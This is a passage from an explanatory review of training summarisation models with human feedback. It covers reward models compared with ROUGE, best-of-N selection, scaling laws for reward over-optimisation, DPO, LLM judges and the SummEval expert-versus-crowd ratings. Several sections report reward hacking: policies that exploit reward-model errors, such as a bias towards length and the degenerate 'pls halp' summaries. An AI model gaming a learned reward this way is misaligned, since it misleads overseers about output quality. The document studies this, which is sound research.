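Stiennon and colleagues then had the Reddit models summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles, without training them on any news summaries. The raters scored the results from 1 to 7.

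| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, imitation of Reddit references | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, feedback on Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, imitation of news references | 300 | 5.40 |
| References | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, imitation of news references | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

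What the feedback model learned from the raters also applied outside Reddit. Its summaries of news articles were nearly as good as those of a model of the same size trained on news, though they were little more than half as long.

Raters again scored the first three sentences of the articles higher than the references. This time the researchers examined 143 of the comparisons and looked closely at the 20 in which the opening sentences scored at least 3 points higher. In 13 of these, the reference left out a key point, often because the newspaper had written the highlights for people who had already seen the headline. In 10, the reference contained information that was not in the article. The raters' judgements were mostly reasonable, so some of the 2019 raters who preferred copied news sentences to the references may also have had good reasons.

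### The effect of length

Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the feedback models learned to write summaries close to the maximum length. A model could therefore do better in the comparisons without getting any better at choosing or expressing what matters. To separate the two effects, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the raters' choices. In the notation used here, it predicts

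probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(q_A − q_B + k × log(length_A / length_B))

Here q is the quality of each system, k is the strength of the preference for length, and σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss. When two summaries are equally long, the logarithm is 0, so only the difference in quality remains.

After controlling for length, the preference for the 6.7B feedback model's summaries over the references drops from about 70% to about 65%. Length therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the model's lead over an even split, and about a third of the gap between it and the imitation model of the same size.

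This correction assumes that extra length helps every system equally, which the news ratings give some reason to doubt. In those ratings, an extra 100 characters was associated with a rise of 0.14 points for the references, 0.87 for the 6.7B feedback model and 1.28 for the smaller one. OpenAI also says that the larger model's news summaries rate higher than the references once length is taken into account, but nobody can tell from these data how good its summaries would have been at the references' average length of 314 characters. Its summaries averaged 175 characters with a standard deviation of 30, so almost none were that long. Its rating would reach about 6.5 at 314 characters if it kept rising by 0.87 points per 100 characters.

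The preference for length also may not be a mistake. A longer summary can include more of the post, and coverage was one of the qualities the raters judged. The task set a maximum length but gave no reward for staying below it, so a good writer would probably have used most of the space too. A reader who wants the shortest possible summary might choose differently.

### What agreement with the researchers can show

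Stiennon and colleagues treat the high agreement between raters and researchers as one sign that the raters' preferences reflect a real difference in quality. The 77% and 73% figures given earlier come from comparisons between two summaries by the same small imitation model, the kind of comparison the researchers had labelled most often.

| Comparisons | Who agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two summaries by the 1.3B imitation model | Raters with researchers | 77% |
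| Same | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Training data as a whole | Raters with researchers | 73% |
| Same | Raters with each other | 72% |
| Main evaluation against references | Raters with researchers | 73% |
| Same | Raters with each other | 73% |
| Two summaries by the 6.7B feedback model | Raters with each other | 60% |

After correction for chance, 73% agreement becomes a kappa of only about 0.46, and 60% becomes about 0.2. The 60% figure has a standard error of 6 points, but a drop in agreement would not be surprising, because a better model makes fewer of the obvious errors that settle a comparison.

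Much of the disagreement was probably due to carelessness or indecision. A single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the majority choice of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. Researchers who discussed a comparison with each other ended up agreeing about 95% of the time, although some may have given way without being convinced.

The agreement between raters and researchers rules out a repeat of 2019, when the raters applied a standard that the researchers did not share. It is much weaker evidence that the summaries are good for anyone else. The researchers' stated goal was to produce summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". They wrote the instructions, explained their own choices to the raters and kept the people who agreed with them. This process would have produced high agreement even if the researchers had unusual tastes, as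 long as they could teach those tastes to others.

A bias that researchers and raters share raises the rate at which they agree. In one set of comparisons, researchers chose the longer summary 55.5% of the time and raters 54.4%. The researchers' figure is too uncertain to show a preference for length on its own, but if both groups do prefer longer summaries, their agreement rate will not reveal it.

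Ziegler and colleagues' warning about using the same raters for training and evaluation also still applied, because OpenAI's own raters supplied both the training data and the final judgements. Readers whom the researchers had not trained would have provided a stronger test, especially as experts and crowdworkers can disagree about the same summaries. The 61% and 70% show that the method produced more of what the researchers had sensibly defined as quality, but not how often an ordinary Reddit user would have made the same choice.

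The experiment also did not test whether the thousands of hours that raters spent choosing between summaries would have been better spent writing good ones for the model to imitate. That comparison would have cost too much. The feedback model's advantage over imitation may partly reflect the poor quality of the Reddit summaries that the other models imitated.

### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, made that comparison while trying to train a model on a task that people can't easily judge. A rater needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a typical task in the project. The model, GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it could not read a whole book at once.

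The researchers therefore built each summary from parts:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, which gives about 200 passages per book.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result. This leaves about 20 summaries.
4. The model combines up to eight summaries at a time in the same way until a single one remains.

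At every step, the model's input also includes summaries of the earlier text for context. The same model performs every step. The researchers trained it much as Stiennon and colleagues had, first on summaries written by raters and then by reinforcement learning on the raters' comparisons of summaries.

Raters judged each summary only against the text the model had just summarised, which at later steps was itself a series of summaries. This made the work manageable, but it meant that raters could miss errors from earlier steps. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. In the context of the chapter, this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. If the next summary repeats the proposal, it is faithful to its input, so a rater following the instructions has no reason to mark it down. Wu and colleagues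 would have liked raters to consult the original text, but this would have complicated the system and the raters' task, and the model could not have read so much text.

The researchers dealt with length by asking raters instead to treat each summary's length as its budget and choose the summary that made better use of its budget. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings, so they did not need to correct for it afterwards.

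### Ratings from people who had read the book

For the final evaluation, two raters read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Each rater wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and the other rater's. The two agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better. This was a stricter test than the training, because raters who had read the book could notice errors from any stage of the process.

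The best model, with 175 billion parameters, received 6 out of 7 for just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 for just over 15%. On average, its summaries were far worse than the human ones. Their ratings were also much lower than those for any single step, because errors built up from step to step. Many read like lists of events. The model often confused characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. Nonfiction was easier. When the researchers ranked all 40 books by average rating, the six nonfiction books came 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th.

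Feedback on the later steps helped little. A model trained only on the opening section of each book, up to the first combined summary, did about as well as one trained on all the steps. This may be because raters agreed less with each other when they worked from incoherent summaries, which made their feedback on the later steps a poorer training signal.

The researchers also tested whether raters' time is better spent comparing summaries or writing them. They used a smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, and only summaries of single passages. Training on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 written summaries. When both datasets were doubled in size, the mixture was clearly better. A comparison took 1.8 minutes, while reading a passage and writing a summary took 6.5 minutes. These results fill the gap left by the 2020 study, at least for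 short passages and for a model that can already write a passable summary.

### What became of the method

All of these models are now obsolete, but the training method spread far beyond summarisation. OpenAI soon used the same sequence of imitation learning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 follow instructions of all kinds, and it became a standard part of building chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 2-Chat. Many developers have since replaced parts of it, some using direct preference optimisation and others using an LLM instead of people to compare outputs.

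*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an open reproduction of the Reddit experiment, built on the Pythia family of models. The gains again grew with model size, and the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. The training procedure therefore works outside OpenAI, although this doesn't show whether other raters would share the original raters' preferences.

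Current models can read an entire novel at once, so developers no longer have to build its summary from hundreds of small pieces. Checking the summary is still slow for a person who hasn't read the book. To help raters, OpenAI later showed them eight model-written criticisms of each summary, in experiments with summaries of shorter texts. These raters found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries than raters who worked without help.

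## The reward model compared with ROUGE on Reddit summaries

OpenAI trained a reward model to score summaries using tens of thousands of comparisons made by its raters. Training on ROUGE would have been far cheaper, since the Reddit posts came with reference summaries. But when other researchers had earlier trained on ROUGE to summarise news articles, the summaries became hard to read.

### Training on ROUGE

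*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used ROUGE-L as the reward. The model wrote two summaries of each article, one by drawing each word at random according to its predicted probabilities and the other by always taking the most probable word. Training made the random summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less probable if it had the lower. Crowdworkers then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary.

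| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of references | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L as reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest ROUGE-1 and the least readable summaries. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the imitation model's summary, because a matching word counts as much in a fragment as in a sentence. When the researchers used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

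Combining the reward with imitation solved the problem. The imitation part served roughly the same purpose as the KL penalty in OpenAI's method. A year later, Chen and Bansal's *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the ROUGE-only model out of its score comparison because the model's summaries were so hard to read.

### A reward learned from 2,500 summaries

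Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, replaced ROUGE with a reward learned from human ratings. They used existing data in which five crowdworkers had rated each of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. The forms of ROUGE they tested had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.29 with the average ratings. A small network trained to predict which of two summaries had the higher rating reached 0.51 on summaries outside its training data, without using a reference summary.

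A reward also has to pick out the best summaries. Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if it had a high average rating and was among the top two of the five for its article. Of the summaries that ROUGE-2 identified as good, 41% met this definition, compared with 56% for the learned reward.

The researchers then trained Chen and Bansal's summariser once with each reward. Three people rated the results for 20 articles from 1 to 3. The average rating was 1.75 with ROUGE as the reward and 2.20 with the learned reward, although ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2. The test was small, and the system had little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward, because the reward affected only which sentences it took from the article. A separate component, trained by imitation, rephrased them. OpenAI's policies generated every word of their summaries, which made mistakes in the reward model more dangerous.

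### Agreement with raters

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often automatic metrics agreed with a rater about which of two summaries was better. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so a metric could not achieve high agreement just by giving higher scores to a better model's summaries.

| What predicts the rater's choice | Reddit, 6.7B imitation model | Reddit, 6.7B feedback model | News, 6.7B imitation model |
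|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| 1.3B reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Length (longer is better) | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| Log probability | 54.3% | 47.3% | 47.6% |

The larger reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as a second rater did. The combined vote of several raters predicted it better, with 74.5% accuracy on news summaries, so the reward model had not learned all the preferences that raters share.

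ROUGE was no better than chance at predicting which of the feedback model's summaries people preferred. These comparisons were harder for people too, but the 6.7B reward model still did better than chance. The feedback models' Reddit summaries also scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the imitation models' summaries, so a developer who relied on ROUGE would have wrongly concluded that human feedback had made the summaries worse.

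These results also cast doubt on experiments that use ROUGE in place of human judgement. In *Make The Most of Prior Data*, Nguyen, Nghiem and colleagues (2022) simulated raters with a program that chose the summary with the higher ROUGE score, apart from some random errors. They then reported their gains in ROUGE. Such an experiment can show that a method learns efficiently from consistent feedback, but not that readers would like the summaries.

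Log probability, the logarithm of the probability that an imitation model gives to the whole summary, did even worse. Every extra token lowers it, so the shorter of two Reddit summaries scored higher at least 70% of the time, while raters tended to prefer the longer one.

Much of the reward model's 66.5% agreement with raters on news could come from summary length. Choosing the longer summary matched the raters 62.4% of the time, and the reward model scored the longer one higher in 64.7% of pairs. This weakens the case Stiennon and colleagues make that the reward model generalises, which rests on its agreement with raters on news despite having no news in its training data.

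### Testing the reward model with altered summaries

To find out what the scores depended on, the researchers asked raters to improve existing summaries with small edits. Other raters, who did not know which version was edited, preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. The 6.7B reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time, and the 1.3B model 79.4%. In one summary of a post about a crush, changing "I don't like her" to "I still like her" raised the score by 0.64, which corresponds to a predicted chance of about 65% that a rater would prefer the edited version.

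In another test, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in summaries. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

The reward models did worse when an improvement made the summary shorter. People preferred the shortened version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7B model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The paper's appendix gives a slightly smaller gap, with 76.2% for people and 66.0% for the model. When an improvement made the summary longer, people and the model favoured the new version almost equally often, at 88.6% and 89.2%. The reward model had apparently learned that longer summaries are usually better, and favoured them even when the extra words didn't improve them.

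Some artificial summaries exposed other weaknesses:

- The 6.7B model scored a post's title higher than the same title written twice in only 58.4% of cases.
- It scored the reference higher than three random sentences from the post in only 59.5% of cases.
- On a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not usually ask for advice, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the references. This raised the 1.3B model's score about two-thirds of the time, and the 6.7B model's about a quarter of the time.

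The preference for an unnecessary question probably comes from the training data, since most of the posts were about relationships and many of their authors wanted advice. Such errors matter little when a reward model compares two ordinary summaries, but in training a policy can learn to use a certain phrase because it always raises the score.

### Choosing the best of N summaries

Best-of-N selection tests a score under this kind of pressure without training a new policy. It works in three steps:

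1. The imitation model writes N different summaries of a post.
2. The reward model, or another metric, scores all of them.
3. The program keeps the summary with the highest score and discards the rest.

A larger N puts more pressure on the score. Only the order of the scores matters, so researchers can compare ROUGE with a reward model even though their scales are different. The method also has an exact formula for how far the selected summaries depart from the model's usual output, measured as KL divergence:

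KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

This gives 1.2 for the best of 8, 3.2 for the best of 64 and 6.6 for the best of 2,048. Each doubling of N adds only about 0.7.

Stiennon and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post, selected among them using ROUGE or a reward model, and asked raters to compare the selected summaries with the references. As the number of samples grew, selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selection by any of the three reward models tested, and its best result was substantially lower. ROUGE did worse even though it was calculated using the reference, which the reward models were not given.

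Best-of-N and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality when their average reward was the same. Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from the starting model to reach that reward.

### When the reward model stops working

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before its summaries got worse. They trained several policies with KL penalties ranging from strong to weak, and raters compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

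Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. As optimisation continued, raters liked them less and less, while the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

The most extreme policy the paper illustrates had a KL divergence of 250. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended "pls halp". It used nearly the same phrases for posts about gymnastics, a roommate's rent and a girlfriend's ex. The summaries still gave a rough idea of each post. Most ended with a plea for help, similar to the added "What should I do?" that the 1.3B reward model preferred, although this experiment used an earlier version of that model.

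By comparison, OpenAI's final policies had KL divergences of 18 (1.3B) and 14 (6.7B). For a 48-token summary, a divergence of 18 means each token is typically about 1.5 times as probable under the tuned policy as under the starting model, while a divergence of 250 means about 180 times.

The reward model's training data contained almost no texts like these. According to the paper's breakdown of the data, only about 5.5% of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy had a KL divergence of just 1.8. This is one reason to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, as OpenAI did for its final reward model.

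### A curve for over-optimisation

Measuring this decline precisely with people would take a huge number of ratings, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the "true" scores instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and the researchers used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and tracked the large model's scores.

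For best-of-N, the true score followed the curve

R = d × (a − b × d), where d = √KL

R is the gain over the starting model. The number a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the gain as d grows. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.1, it looks like this:

| d | KL divergence | Gain R |
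|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

At d = 10, the optimisation has produced no net improvement, even though the reward model's score may have risen throughout. In practice, best-of-N could not reach the peak, which is at a KL divergence of 25 and would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. With b = 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which would take about 1,400 samples.

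Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a slightly different curve, R = d × (a − b × log d), with its own values of a and b.

Random errors alone would not produce such a decline. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. Texts that score 2 points above the mean will then be only 1 point above it in true quality, on average, because some high scores are due to lucky errors. Higher-scoring texts will still tend to be better. For quality to fall, the errors must follow some other pattern, such as being much larger for unusual texts.

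Larger reward models and more training data raised the true score that optimisation could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Contrary to expectation, the KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early, because the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

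The main limitation is that their "true" reward was itself a model. Unlike human raters, it was perfectly consistent, and it probably made some of the same errors as the smaller models, which had a similar design and were trained on its labels. A policy could also have found texts that the large model overrated, in which case human ratings would have declined earlier or more steeply. The general shape does not depend on this set-up, since Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with human raters. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found this pattern in best-of-N selection on school mathematics problems, which have known correct answers.

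Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their formula, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may reach. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. The reason is similar to what happens when someone picks the largest of M random numbers from a normal distribution: the expected maximum keeps growing with M, but very slowly.

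The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, but those experiments used general prompts, and the "true" reward was again a model, with 70 billion parameters. If the formula also holds for Reddit summaries, doubling OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons would have raised the maximum gain by only a few per cent. Stiennon and colleagues likewise found that doubling the data raised their reward model's accuracy by just 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8.

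### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) might seem to avoid the problem, because it has no separate reward model to exploit. Its loss for each preference pair is

loss = −log σ(β × log(π(better) / π_start(better)) − β × log(π(worse) / π_start(worse)))

This is the reward model's loss from earlier, with the score r replaced by β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an output to the starting model's. The policy is in effect its own reward model. As with the KL penalty, a smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model.

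Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on the same Reddit data. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with the references. The models' win rate rose and then fell as they moved further from their starting point, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

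Policies with a small β did best after training on only a quarter of the data, and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline, so the models must have been exploiting something else as well.

For DPO, the share of preference pairs that a policy ranked correctly, a usual training statistic, had almost no relation to how often its summaries won. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which concerns only the summaries in the pairs and so doesn't determine the probabilities of all the other summaries the policy could write.

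A variant called IS-DPO avoided the decline on Reddit summaries by keeping the policy much closer to its starting point, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025). The measure of quality was again a reward model.

### Models as the final judges

Recent studies of Reddit summaries often use a language model as the judge. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) used GPT-4, while *SAW* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the post, the reference summary and a list of criteria. Such models are much cheaper than human judges and probably much better than ROUGE, but the results can depend on which model the researchers choose.

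*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) compares two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax, by how often their summaries beat those of an imitation model.

| Base model and judge | PPO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, reward model | 65.8% | 62.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, reward model | 63.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 | 68.4% | 67.9% |

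With both base models, GPT-4 and the reward model rated different algorithms as better. GPT-4's results were close to a tie, with the algorithms within a point of each other, but the reward model showed a gap of six points on Llama 2. The study also used this reward model to identify the unsatisfactory summaries that its new method was meant to correct. In three of four comparisons, the method's gain was larger when measured by the reward model than by GPT-4, as one would expect if part of the improvement were specific to the reward model's score.

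Some researchers still collect human ratings. *HAEPO* (2025) reports average ratings of 4.4 for its new training algorithm, 3.9 for the existing algorithm GRPO and 3.5 for DPO, all on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The standard deviations were as large as 0.8, so the order is uncertain. HAEPO and GRPO used the same reward, which combined similarity to the reference with closeness in length, so comparing their ratings does little to show whether that reward was a good one.

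*Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) trains a summariser on an automatic scorer for completeness and conciseness, and acknowledges that qualities the scorer misses, such as fluency, could suffer. Fluency did suffer in the model that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE. A quick look at the output can catch the worst cases. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewarded summaries for staying on topic. Two of the researchers read 200 random summaries to check whether the model was just repeating topic words, and found no sign of it. A check like this would have caught "pls halp", but it would probably have missed a reward model's slight bias towards longer summaries.

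## Experts and crowdworkers rating the same summaries

Researchers usually test a metric or an LLM judge against one human score per text, the average or median of several ratings. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) instead published the individual ratings that two separate panels gave to the same summaries, and the two panels' scores were almost unrelated.

The collection contains 1,600 summaries by 16 systems, which all summarised the same 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Five crowdworkers and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each had at least 10,000 accepted tasks and earned about $12 an hour. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation, and the third had written a student thesis on it. Both groups received the same instructions.

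### Four criteria for a good summary

- Coherence: the sentences build on each other. One summary opens with a holidaymaker who filmed an accident outside Buckingham Palace and goes on "he lost his footing", as if the holidaymaker had slipped and not the guard. The experts gave it 2.7 for coherence but 4.7 for fluency.
- Consistency: the article supports every statement. The same fluent summary says that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover", and got 2.0 for consistency. The guard had slipped on the cover.
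- Fluency: each sentence is well formed. Another summary of the article got 5.0 for consistency but only 1.7 for fluency, because it says that the incident was "caught on camera camera camera".
- Relevance: the summary contains what matters and little else. A reference about the footballer Radamel Falcao got 5.0 for fluency but 2.3 for relevance. It ends by telling readers to click for more Manchester United news.

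The crowdworkers scored these summaries quite differently. Each cell gives the experts' average first and the crowdworkers' second.

| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, no obvious faults | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
| Guard, "manhole cover" | 2.7 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 4.0 |
| Guard, "camera camera camera" | 3.3 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.2 |
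| Falcao reference | 3.0 / 3.0 | 2.0 / 3.6 | 5.0 / 3.0 | 2.3 / 4.4 |

Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers let their overall impression of a summary affect all four scores. They also think the crowdworkers mistook the repeated "camera" for a factual error, but this is doubtful, since the crowdworkers' lowest score for that summary was for fluency.

Rating each criterion separately can expose weaknesses that a single score would hide. The experts gave Chen and Bansal's summariser, which learned from ROUGE, an average of 4.67 for consistency but 2.38 for coherence. Like OpenAI's raters, the experts preferred the first three sentences of the articles to the references, scoring them higher on all four criteria.

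### Two panels, almost no correlation

At first, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowdworkers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.49. In a second round, the experts could see each other's scores and re-examined any of their own that were more than 2 points away from a colleague's, and alpha rose to 0.71. Some of this rise may be conformity, although the researchers encouraged the experts to stay critical.

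Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores within each panel and found a Pearson correlation close to 0 between the experts' and crowdworkers' averages. They took this as a sign that the crowd ratings were poor and used only the experts' scores to evaluate automatic metrics.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined how the choice of panel affects an LLM judge's apparent quality. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, scored all 1,600 summaries on each criterion. Each score is the average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each digit, so 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 gives 4.4. The table shows the correlations between the judge's scores and each panel's average.

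| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

A developer would find this judge useful when testing it against the experts but worthless when testing it against the crowdworkers. The judge's weakness can't explain the difference, because the three experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. The judge's correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.55 for the largest, but its correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

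The crowdworkers agreed with each other too much for random answers to explain the low correlations. Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Narayanan estimates the reliability of the crowd's average at 0.83, which means that a second panel of five similar workers should reproduce about 83% of its variance. The usual correction for noise, which divides a correlation by the square root of the reliability, raises 0.04 to 0.044.

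Narayanan also tested whether the crowdworkers' four ratings all reflected overall quality. If they did, the crowdworkers' overall scores should match the experts', but the correlation was only 0.07. The crowdworkers' scores were also almost unrelated to summary length.

### What the scores vary with

To find out what each panel was responding to, Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in its scores depended on the system that wrote the summary, and how much on the article. The measure is

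η² = variation of the group averages around the overall average / total variation of the scores

Each group contains either the 100 summaries that one system wrote or the 16 summaries of one article. η² is 1 when scores differ between groups but not within them. It is slightly above 0 even for random groups, because their averages differ by chance. With 1,600 scores, the value expected by chance is 15/1,599, or 0.9%, for the 16 systems and 99/1,599, or 6.2%, for the 100 articles.

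| Criterion | System: experts | System: crowd | System: judge | Article: experts | Article: crowd | Article: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 30.0% | 0.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% | 12.8% | 16.1% |
| Consistency | 33.9% | 1.0% | 44.9% | 5.4% | 15.5% | 12.8% |
| Fluency | 24.2% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 8.9% | 10.9% | 14.0% |
| Relevance | 17.9% | 1.2% | 32.3% | 23.2% | 15.2% | 17.8% |

The experts' scores depended heavily on which system had written the summary, and the judge's even more so. The crowdworkers' scores did not depend on the system at all, although the experts' average coherence scores for the systems ranged from 2.28 to 4.18. The crowdworkers' ratings are therefore useless for ranking these systems, however reliable they look. Their scores did vary with the article, whichever system had summarised it, perhaps because they found some stories more interesting or easier to follow.

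Narayanan does not identify the cause of the gap between the panels and warns against attributing it to the crowdworkers' skill, since only the experts had a second round. The figures are also puzzling because article and system together account for at most 17% of the variation in the crowd's scores, yet about 83% of that variation should be reproducible. The crowdworkers must mostly have agreed about individual summaries, for reasons unrelated to the system, the length or anything the experts noticed.

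It is hard to think of a quality that would fit this description, but a clerical error would fit it well. If someone had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other and some articles would still score higher than others, but every other pattern would disappear. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published agreement figures, which such an error would not have changed. New crowd ratings for a sample of the summaries could show whether the ratings were mismatched.

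Results from another dataset suggest that such a wide gap is unusual. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. On the 2,885 comparisons where both pairs of raters were unanimous, the crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners only 9.2% of the time. Both groups ranked the six chatbots in the same order. Three LLM judges agreed with the crowdworkers slightly more often than with the experts, the reverse of the SummEval result. Crowd and expert ratings of translations have also diverged, but much less than in SummEval.

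### Judges that contradict themselves

An LLM judge may also score the same summary differently from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on the same summaries with the same prompt. The judges only had to label each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. Alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3.

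Taking the majority answer of the three runs raised Qwen3's accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6%. Switching off random sampling makes a judge give the same answer every time, but it did not improve accuracy, which was 79.2%.

On SummEval, all three judges scored fluency inconsistently from one run to the next. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with the experts. Alphas between the judges and the experts were 0.48 to 0.64 on the three criteria other than fluency. On fluency, alpha was −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5.

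Alpha, unlike a correlation, falls when one rater scores everything lower than another, so a negative alpha doesn't necessarily mean that the judges prefer clumsy sentences. The experts gave most summaries close to 5 for fluency. The judges may have scored them lower because they were instructed to look for formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case. Measured by correlation, Narayanan's judge agreed fairly well with the experts on fluency.

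Haldar and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' scores from the judges' internal activations. Its alpha for fluency was between 0.56 and 0.60, so the activations contained information about fluency that was missing from the judges' scores. But the classifier had an advantage over the judges because it could learn from the training data how generous the experts were.

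### What a pooled label hides

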